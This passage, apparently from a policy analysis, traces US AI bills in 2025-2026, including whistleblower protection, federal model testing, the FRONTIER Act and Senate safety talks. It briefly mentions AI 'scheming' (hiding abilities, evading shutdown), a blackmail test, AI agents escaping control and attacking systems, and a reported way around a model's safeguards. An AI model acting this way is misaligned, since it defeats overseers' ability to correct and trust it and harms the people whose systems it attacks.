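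The phrase is therefore less vague than it looks, but courts have had little chance to apply it to frontier AI models, and experts may disagree about whether a harm from such a model is likely at all. This uncertainty is at least as bad for the worker as for the company, since the worker has to decide whether to risk a job without knowing how a court would apply the phrase.

Gitau and colleagues are more concerned about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The bill does not define an appropriate response. They would delete the phrase because they fear that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any measure it took, however cosmetic.

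They are right that the phrase invites litigation, but they probably overstate the burden. The bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that the company's conduct is a violation, and that standard covers the company's response as well as the danger. If the company in the biological weapons example had added a filter that the employee could get around in minutes, she would have to show only that she had good reason to think the filter was inadequate, not prove that it was. Deleting the phrase would still be simpler, and would also protect someone who reported a danger before the company had responded.

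### Could companies lose trade secrets?

Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that a badly drafted law could let a resentful employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. They think S. 1792 avoids this because it protects only reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials, not to journalists or watchdog groups. Grassley likewise said the bill was not about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's law while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

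This answers most of the objection, but the bill does not require Congress to keep a disclosure private. A senator who receives a secret could repeat it in a speech, and the arbitrator refused Wynn-Williams an exception for legislators for that reason.

The bill protects only a "lawful act", which could also be a problem for employees who reveal trade secrets. The existing trade-secret immunity does not cover reports of a danger that involves no violation of law, so a company could argue that revealing a secret to explain such a danger was unlawful and that the Act did not apply. Courts might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity.

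### Is the bill too narrow?

Most published criticism of the bill comes from supporters who want it to do more. The August 2026 critique by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch and the longer analysis by Gitau and colleagues both call for protecting outside testers and equity. The two share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Frontier AI companies rely on outside organisations to test their models. A researcher at one of these organisations could discover that a company had published only the favourable results. The bill would bar the testing organisation from punishing the researcher for reporting this, but the AI company could still cut off access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

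Grassley saw a similar problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section he wrote with Senator Patrick Leahy. Both later objected that the Department of Labor was reading the section too narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress responded in 2010 by extending the law to subsidiaries.

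Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to state expressly that taking back an employee's equity is a form of retaliation. Employees of private companies often depend on company-organised sales to sell their shares, so a company can put pressure on them without firing anyone. A court might decide that the bill's general ban on discrimination already covers this, but an employee with as much at stake as Daniel Kokotajlo had at OpenAI would not want to rely on that.

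Gitau and colleagues propose several further changes:

- Cover violations of state AI laws, which are developing faster than federal ones.
- Protect workers who help a colleague make a disclosure or who refuse to break the law.
- Presume retaliation if the company punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, as California does.
- Prevent employers from using a worker's visa as a threat.
- Fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.
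- Protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

The visa proposal addresses the legitimate fear that an engineer on a visa who loses her job may also lose the right to stay in the country. Fines would also help. Gitau and colleagues say that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But a judgment also brings publicity and reveals internal documents, so it deters companies more than the payout alone would.

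Letting employees go straight to the public would be harder to add to the bill. Gitau and colleagues admit that this would be unprecedented in the United States. It would also weaken the best reply to concerns about trade secrets, which is that the bill limits who can receive a report. The equity and visa changes have no such drawback, so they seem the easiest to add.

Luskin would extend the bill to protect workers who report that a company broke its own safety rules, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example. Workers would then not have to show a danger, but companies might respond by writing vaguer rules. California's rules on safety frameworks avoid some of that problem, but S. 1792 covers only violations of federal law.

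### Rewards and expert recipients

The bill offers whistleblowers no financial reward for coming forward. Rewards seem to work well elsewhere. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin writes that whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70 percent, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023.

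Luskin says the bill omits rewards because Congress usually offers them when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Funding them would also be difficult, since a reward normally comes out of the penalty the wrongdoer pays, and a company that has broken no law pays no penalty. Congress would have to create AI rules with fines or find the money elsewhere. AI workers who report securities fraud can still seek an SEC reward.

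The bill also doesn't create an office with the expertise to judge a warning, which Saunders and Margaret Mitchell both wanted in 2024. An employee can report to many recipients, but most members of Congress have no staff who could evaluate a test for biological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the federal body best able to do so. It neither regulates companies nor enforces the law, so the bill might not protect a report to it, and an employee would be safer telling a senator at the same time.

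The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, offers a partial substitute. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The service resembles the hotline for hypothetical questions that Mitchell suggested, but it cannot investigate a company.

### What the industry thinks

No major AI company appears to have publicly supported or opposed S. 1792. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial resistance from the industry. They noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who usually opposes AI regulation, had reacted favourably to the whistleblower protections in a separate state bill, California's SB 53.

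BSA, a trade group for software companies, has lobbied on S. 1792. LegisLetter lists eight filings from BSA and none from any other organisation, but the listing does not show whether BSA supported the bill, opposed it or wanted it changed.

AI companies may have stayed publicly silent on the bill because either position carried risks. A company that opposed it would have to explain why it wanted to be able to punish people for reporting dangers, and one that endorsed it would invite lawsuits from its own staff. Companies may also have seen no need to take a position on a bill that was not advancing.

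### Progress in Congress

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles employment law, and the House sent its version to the Education and Workforce Committee. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they argued that employees, not regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. The signatories included consumer, labour, youth and AI safety groups, but no AI company.

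The bill did not advance after the letter. A July 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no hearing or other committee work after the referral, and BillTrack50 showed the same for the House bill in March.

Supporters have since tried to put whistleblower protection into larger bills. Lieu included it in a package he described as "not designed to be controversial" (Ted Lieu's office, *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). Section 113 of Obernolte's draft bill also includes it (Jay Obernolte's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

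Obernolte's draft would also preempt state AI laws for three years, meaning federal law would override them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A coalition that strongly supported S. 1792 had already rejected such a trade in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), calling federal whistleblower protection "in no way a fair exchange" for the states' power to govern AI. The coalition argued that without meaningful AI laws, employees would have few violations to report and little reason to expect enforcement.

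The coalition is right about enforcement, since a senator who receives a warning cannot order a company to do anything. But S. 1792 does not cover violations of state law, and preemption would not affect its protection for reports of danger. Workers in states such as California would probably lose more, because AI rules there make the general whistleblower law more useful.

The Act's best chance of passing was through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley and Coons filed an amendment to that bill, SA 6115, on June 24 (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe the senators' proposal as nearly identical to S. 1792. They also say it adds protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

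The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up later, not that they rejected it. Senators filed more than 230 amendments that day. On November 17 Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, was still urging Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) to pass the defence bill without new restrictions on AI chips. Negotiations continued into December, and it is not clear whether the whistleblower amendment will be in the final text.

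### Why has it taken so long?

The record does not show why S. 1792 stalled in Cassidy's committee, and Cassidy does not appear to have given a public reason for not acting on it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a hearing or a vote in Cassidy's. As of June 2026, according to LegisLetter, only one of the 23 members of Cassidy's committee had cosponsored the bill, and no senator had joined as a cosponsor for more than eight months.

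The rest is conjecture. Obernolte may want to keep whistleblower protection in his larger package, where it could attract votes from Democrats who dislike preemption. BSA may have privately asked for changes. Or the committee may simply have had other priorities, without anyone privately opposing the bill.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless the protections become law before then, in the defence bill or some other way, Grassley and his cosponsors will have to introduce them again.

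## Which warnings led to legislation?

None of the insiders' warnings about catastrophic risk had produced a federal law by early December 2026. Congress had passed a law against sexual deepfakes, but senators had introduced that bill before the September 2024 hearing. A bill on testing advanced AI, the closest to what Helen Toner and William Saunders wanted, went a year without a vote. It got serious attention only in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems and several employees of AI companies had publicly expressed their fears.

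### How to tell whether testimony led to a bill

A bill can resemble a witness's proposal without owing anything to the witness. Four things would be evidence that testimony led to it:

1. The sponsor cites the testimony.
2. The text matches something a witness asked for.
3. The sponsor attended the hearing.
4. Nobody had already put the idea in a bill.

Attendance is weak evidence of influence because senators go to hearings on subjects they already care about. Matching text can also mislead. David Evan Harris asked for licensing and liability, but he was praising the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which already included both, so the ideas had passed from the senators to him. A citation is more direct evidence, though politicians also cite witnesses to support decisions they have already made. The fourth condition is the strictest because testimony can't be the origin of an idea that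 was already in a bill, but it can still help the bill find supporters.

There is fairly good evidence that the insiders' testimony contributed to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Three of its six original sponsors, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, had questioned the insiders. The bill covers reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, as Toner and Saunders had wanted, and reports of security lapses like the one Saunders described at OpenAI. No earlier bill in Congress seems to have offered AI workers the same protection.

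But the bill's author, Chuck Grassley, did not speak at the hearing. He explained the bill by citing AI workers who felt unable to speak up, some of whom had come to him directly. His office had the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint by July 2024, and he demanded the company's contracts on August 1, almost seven weeks before the hearing. The scandal over those contracts is therefore the more likely origin of the bill. The hearing may have helped him find cosponsors, because three of them had heard Toner and Saunders explain the gap in the law, but he would probably have written some version of the bill anyway.

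### What happened to each proposal

The table pairs each proposal with the closest federal bills. Most bill statuses come from the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe dated August 3, 2026. The rest come from later reports.

| Proposal | Who raised it in 2024 | Where the idea already stood | Closest federal bills | Last known status |
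|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Right to Warn letter | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No vote; also filed as a defence bill amendment |
| Outside testing and audits | Toner, Saunders | 2023 framework | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act; FRONTIER Act | Both introduced |
| Licensing of AI companies | Harris | 2023 framework | Risk Evaluation Act, which only asks for a recommendation | Introduced |
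| Transparency | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | 2023 framework | FRONTIER Act; Coons–Britt disclosure bill | Introduced; announced September 24, 2026 |
| Liability | Toner, Harris | 2023 framework | AI LEAD Act | Introduced |
| Security of model weights | Saunders | Voluntary commitments of 2023 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for reports of weak security | No vote |
| Provenance labels | Harris, Mitchell | 2023 framework | AI Labeling Act; Spot the Fakes Act | Both introduced |
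| Sexual deepfakes | Harris, in passing | Bills before Congress | TAKE IT DOWN Act; DEFIANCE Act | Law since May 2025; passed Senate |
| Election deepfakes | Harris | Bills before Congress | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Introduced |
| Government expertise | Toner, Harris | Bill before Congress | Future of AI Innovation Act | Died in 2024; in a June 2026 House draft |

Saunders's security warning fared worst. The whistleblower bill would protect an engineer who reported that someone could steal a model, but would not require the company to fix the problem. Harris wanted a hard-to-remove signal in AI-made content, and the Spot the Fakes Act would similarly require "indelible verification of provenance". The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people and businesses harmed by AI sue its makers. Both men had attended the hearing, but Hawley had wanted such a right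 since 2023. The RISE Act, a rival bill from Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would give some developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they meet certain conditions.

The proposal for government expertise was popular and had the insiders' support in September 2024, but it failed for reasons unrelated to the hearing. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have made the US AI Safety Institute permanent in law. Its sponsor, Maria Cantwell, said it was one of several bills that left committee in 2024 and "got stuck in the lame duck", the session after an election, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that lawmakers had hoped to attach it to must-pass legislation, but a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected.

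In 2025 Toner also asked a House subcommittee to protect companies from antitrust law when they work together on safety. By August 2026 a bipartisan group in both chambers had introduced a closely matching bill. It would let companies share information about AI security risks and coordinate to delay dangerous models if they give written notice first. The bill would address the complaint in the chatbot users' lawsuit against a joint slowdown. There is no sign that the sponsors took the idea from Toner, and AI companies had their own reasons to want it.

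### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, a year after their hearing with the insiders. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would work as follows:

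1. A company that takes steps to train a system using more than 10²⁶ computing operations has to join the programme. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.
2. On request, the company gives the department the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained.
3. The department tests the system for the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The testers include "red teams" as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent outsiders.
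4. The company gets a formal report on the risks and on safety measures.
5. A company that refuses to take part or hand over the material may not release the system. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day.

S. 2938 would require a company to take part in testing, but once the company had met its duties, the department could not stop a release, however alarming the results. Nor would the company have to wait for the report before releasing its system. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. Under the bill, the department could have demanded the weights and tested the model itself, but OpenAI could still have launched it in September, as it did.

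This is the main difference from the 2023 framework, under which an independent body could have refused a licence. S. 2938 defers the decision on licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also leaves out the framework's right to sue and its duty to tell the public about a model's limits.

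Collecting evidence first is a sensible answer to Toner's complaint that there was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was. A testing bill may also be easier to pass than a licensing requirement, because senators who dislike regulation can vote for tests without committing to any rule. But Saunders said dangerous systems could arrive within three years of the hearing. The bill was introduced one year into that period and asks for recommendations almost a year after it passes, so if he was right, there would be little time to act on them.

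The bill covers a much wider range of risks than most AI bills. Adverse incidents include loss of control, an enemy's use of AI as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets. They also include "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its developers by hiding its abilities or trying to get around a shutdown. The programme would have to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence looked likely, the programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, which could include nationalisation.

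Some of the definitions are too loose to support strict rules. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. Read literally, that includes a shop's chatbot helping a child with homework. This does little harm while the department is only gathering data, but a future licensing law that used the same definition could cover thousands of trivial events.

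The testing would also be classified, so the public and most researchers could learn little about the results. If the department asked for several companies' weights, it would hold an extremely valuable collection. The bill sets no specific rules for protecting the weights, which is a concern given Saunders's warning about theft.

The insiders' testimony may have affected the details of S. 2938, but the bill probably did not begin there. The sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, had led the 2024 hearing, and the bill's passage on scheming closely resembles Saunders's fear of systems that hide their misbehaviour until a company has deployed them. However, the bill names no witness, and the sponsors' framework already included outside testing. By September 2025 they could also have taken the concern about scheming from published experiments, including the blackmail test that Jack Clark had described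 to the House.

Senator Blackburn later included what looks like the same programme in a much larger draft that also covers children's online safety. A contents list from her office includes the headings "obligation to participate" and "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", which are also the headings of the two main parts of S. 2938. In July 2026 she and Cruz discussed her proposal with President Trump, who did not give it his final endorsement, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

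### Deepfakes and children

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the only enacted law on Steptoe's list. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. Klobuchar attended the insiders' hearing, but the law does not meet the fourth condition.

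Durbin's DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue whoever made or shared them. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but had passed an earlier version in July 2024, before the insiders testified. The House has not passed it. Klobuchar's ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates, which Harris had praised at the hearing, did not pass the Senate in the 118th Congress and has not passed it in the 119th.

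The link between testimony and a bill is much clearer for children's safety, although the witnesses weren't insiders. In September 2025 Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, testified to Hawley's subcommittee with other parents. Six weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), it would ban companies from giving minors AI companions, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors companions that produce sexual content. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026 (The Machine Herald, 2026).

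Other bills on children also advanced. Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act would require "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called the bill an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive free speech challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's online safety. The bill reached the full Senate with unanimous committee support, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to a machine.

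The successful measures addressed harm to identifiable victims. Their rules were narrow, and a company could follow them without delaying its next model. Republicans who opposed general AI regulation, such as Cruz, could sponsor them. Saunders, by contrast, had asked for rules that might delay a company's most valuable product to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened.

### How the safety bills came back

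House members wrote their own safety bill before the warnings of September 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. It included whistleblower protections and the text on the federal testing institute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). By early August they had turned its safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

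The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, how they handle catastrophic risk. Toner had asked the Senate for almost exactly that in 2024. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, had followed the OpenAI contracts closely that summer, but neither sponsor sat on the subcommittee Toner addressed, and there is no evidence that they took the idea from her.

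The bill has an emergency power that S. 2938 lacks. If an outside assessor thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes. This power would have given someone outside OpenAI a way to stop Astra, but only after a written finding that the danger was imminent. OpenAI's view that it could not rule out a dangerous ability might not have been enough.

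The two bills also differ on secrecy. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", in the Commerce Department instead of the national security agencies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). S. 2938 would classify the tests. Classification makes sense for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, but it makes much less sense for a report on whether a company followed its own safety plan.

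By early August, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to act after one. None of these House bills had enough support to pass.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that his warning and those of his colleagues, coming after the summer's agent attacks, revived the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to the country's computer systems, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough."

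Hawley gave Roll Call a milder reason for the bill, saying he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". That description understates a bill with fines of a million dollars a day, and Hawley probably meant it for Republicans who did not want to contradict Trump.

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that on September 24, Chris Coons, Schatz and the Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma announced another bill, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies. Coons and Schatz had both sponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was planning a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

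### The Senate negotiations

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on the bill with the best chance of passing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only viable option before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week. Thune could schedule a vote, Cruz chaired the committee responsible, and Klobuchar could win Democratic support, so they could get around most of the obstacles that had stopped S. 2938.

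The senators published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The power to block releases took the draft further than S. 2938 and closer to the 2023 licensing idea, even though Cruz had attacked prior approval at his hearing with Sam Altman in 2025.

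Coxon's resignation seems to have made the talks on the bill more urgent, but it did not start them. Gold's Semafor story described a bill already in the works and lawmakers whom the resignation "jolted awake". LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited that story but wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced a bill on AI innovation and accountability in 2023, and a committee had approved it before that Congress ended. Cruz had also cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

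The negotiators never settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. On September 9, she wrote on X that she opposed light-touch regulation and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) thought this split over how far to go suggested difficulties ahead.

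The scope may also have been a problem. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", but the events that had alarmed Congress involved hacking and agents that escaped control. A bill limited to those threats would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold. The subject of the disagreements is unclear, and Anthropic did not necessarily want weaker rules. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory outside testing that would let governments block high-risk releases, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

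The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November election. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before then was "essentially shut". By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that, without bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

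### Blocked shortcuts, an inquiry and an accord

Senators who sought unanimous consent for AI bills had mixed results. In December 2023 Cruz objected when Hawley tried to pass his and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill. In July 2024 Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, blocked two of Klobuchar's bills on AI in elections. The Senate did pass the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent. The method suits a narrow bill that no senator wants to be seen opposing, so it is a poor way to pass a bill that lets the government block a company's products.

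Hawley could open an inquiry without the Senate's agreement. His investigation of OpenAI and Blumenthal's demand for a full list of escaped agents, both in September 2026, could produce a company's own records, which the 2024 hearing had lacked. But neither action created a rule, and neither senator had yet backed his letter with a subpoena.

The White House acted faster. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on September 15 that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to a meeting. Two weeks later, on the day news came out that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed the safety accord with six companies. The accord relied on self-policing, so it had much the same weakness as the voluntary commitments of 2023. It also gave members of Congress who were reluctant to legislate a reason to wait and see whether it worked.

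### The opponents' case

Republican leaders made several arguments, and not all of them dismissed the danger. Johnson thought warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do it themselves, and "they don't need the government to tell them". He feared that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. In a television interview, he said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

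His point about a moratorium is a fair objection to Sanders's plan, but S. 2938 does not call for a pause, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a pause only for a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. His confidence in the companies is harder to defend, given the competitive pressure Harris had described.

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. He said China's president had just announced that nothing would hold back AI in China. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He had some evidence for this, since in June his administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around one model's safeguards. But export controls are meant to keep technology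 from foreigners and don't give the government a regular way to test a model before Americans use it.

Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to work out first how to regulate themselves and what penalties they needed for those who broke the rules. Congress could then, in his view, put some of that into law. This is a more serious version of the voluntary approach because it ends in binding rules, although companies would still write the first draft of them.

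Preemption, or overriding state laws with federal law, divided supporters of AI regulation as well as opponents. Altman told Cruz in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a tax bill. Supporters of preemption tried again with the defence bill that December and failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited an alliance that included Sanders, child safety groups and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Its members objected to overriding state laws without replacing them with a meaningful federal standard.

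Obernolte and Trahan responded by offering both together. Roll Call reported that their June draft would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years, but not laws on using them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California and New York, and the one Illinois had just passed when the draft appeared. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

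The FRONTIER Act would override less state law, but it would stop states from imposing new requirements that developers be transparent about catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Limiting state rules in exchange for federal ones is reasonable if the federal rules pass intact. But state laws already protect some AI workers, and a federal bill can lose its strongest provisions before a vote.

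### October to December 2026

The midterm election did not end the deadlock. In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic AI risk, and on the same day a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's plan gave Democrats an alternative to the Klobuchar talks and may have made agreement with Cruz harder.

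Trump softened his language but did not change his position much. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

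That left the annual defence bill, for which Grassley had filed his whistleblower amendment, as the most realistic route for any of the proposals. In September, Lieu had already privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House.

### Did testimony or incidents move members more?

Incidents seem to have moved members more than testimony did, at least on catastrophic risk. Hawley and Blumenthal heard Saunders's warnings under oath in 2024 but took a year to introduce S. 2938, which then sat in committee for almost another year. The two senators pressed the leadership for a vote within two months of the Hugging Face attack, and their letter relied on what AI agents had done. Solender also pointed out that crises have prompted most of the recent bipartisan laws.

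It is hard to separate the effect of the insiders' public warnings from that of the incidents because they came so close together. Coxon's resignation clearly affected the timing. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after Coxon and others spoke out, and lawmakers had reacted less strongly to the Hugging Face attack alone. But House members had introduced the FRONTIER and kill switch bills by August 3, a month before he resigned. Coxon's warning probably influenced members more than Saunders's had because it followed a real attack.

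Testimony had some influence. The hearing put the gap in whistleblower law on the record, and testimony from Garcia and the other parents led to a bill within weeks. But the incidents did not persuade the people who decide which bills get a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at the Senate Republicans' policy lunch on September 15, even amid the alarm.
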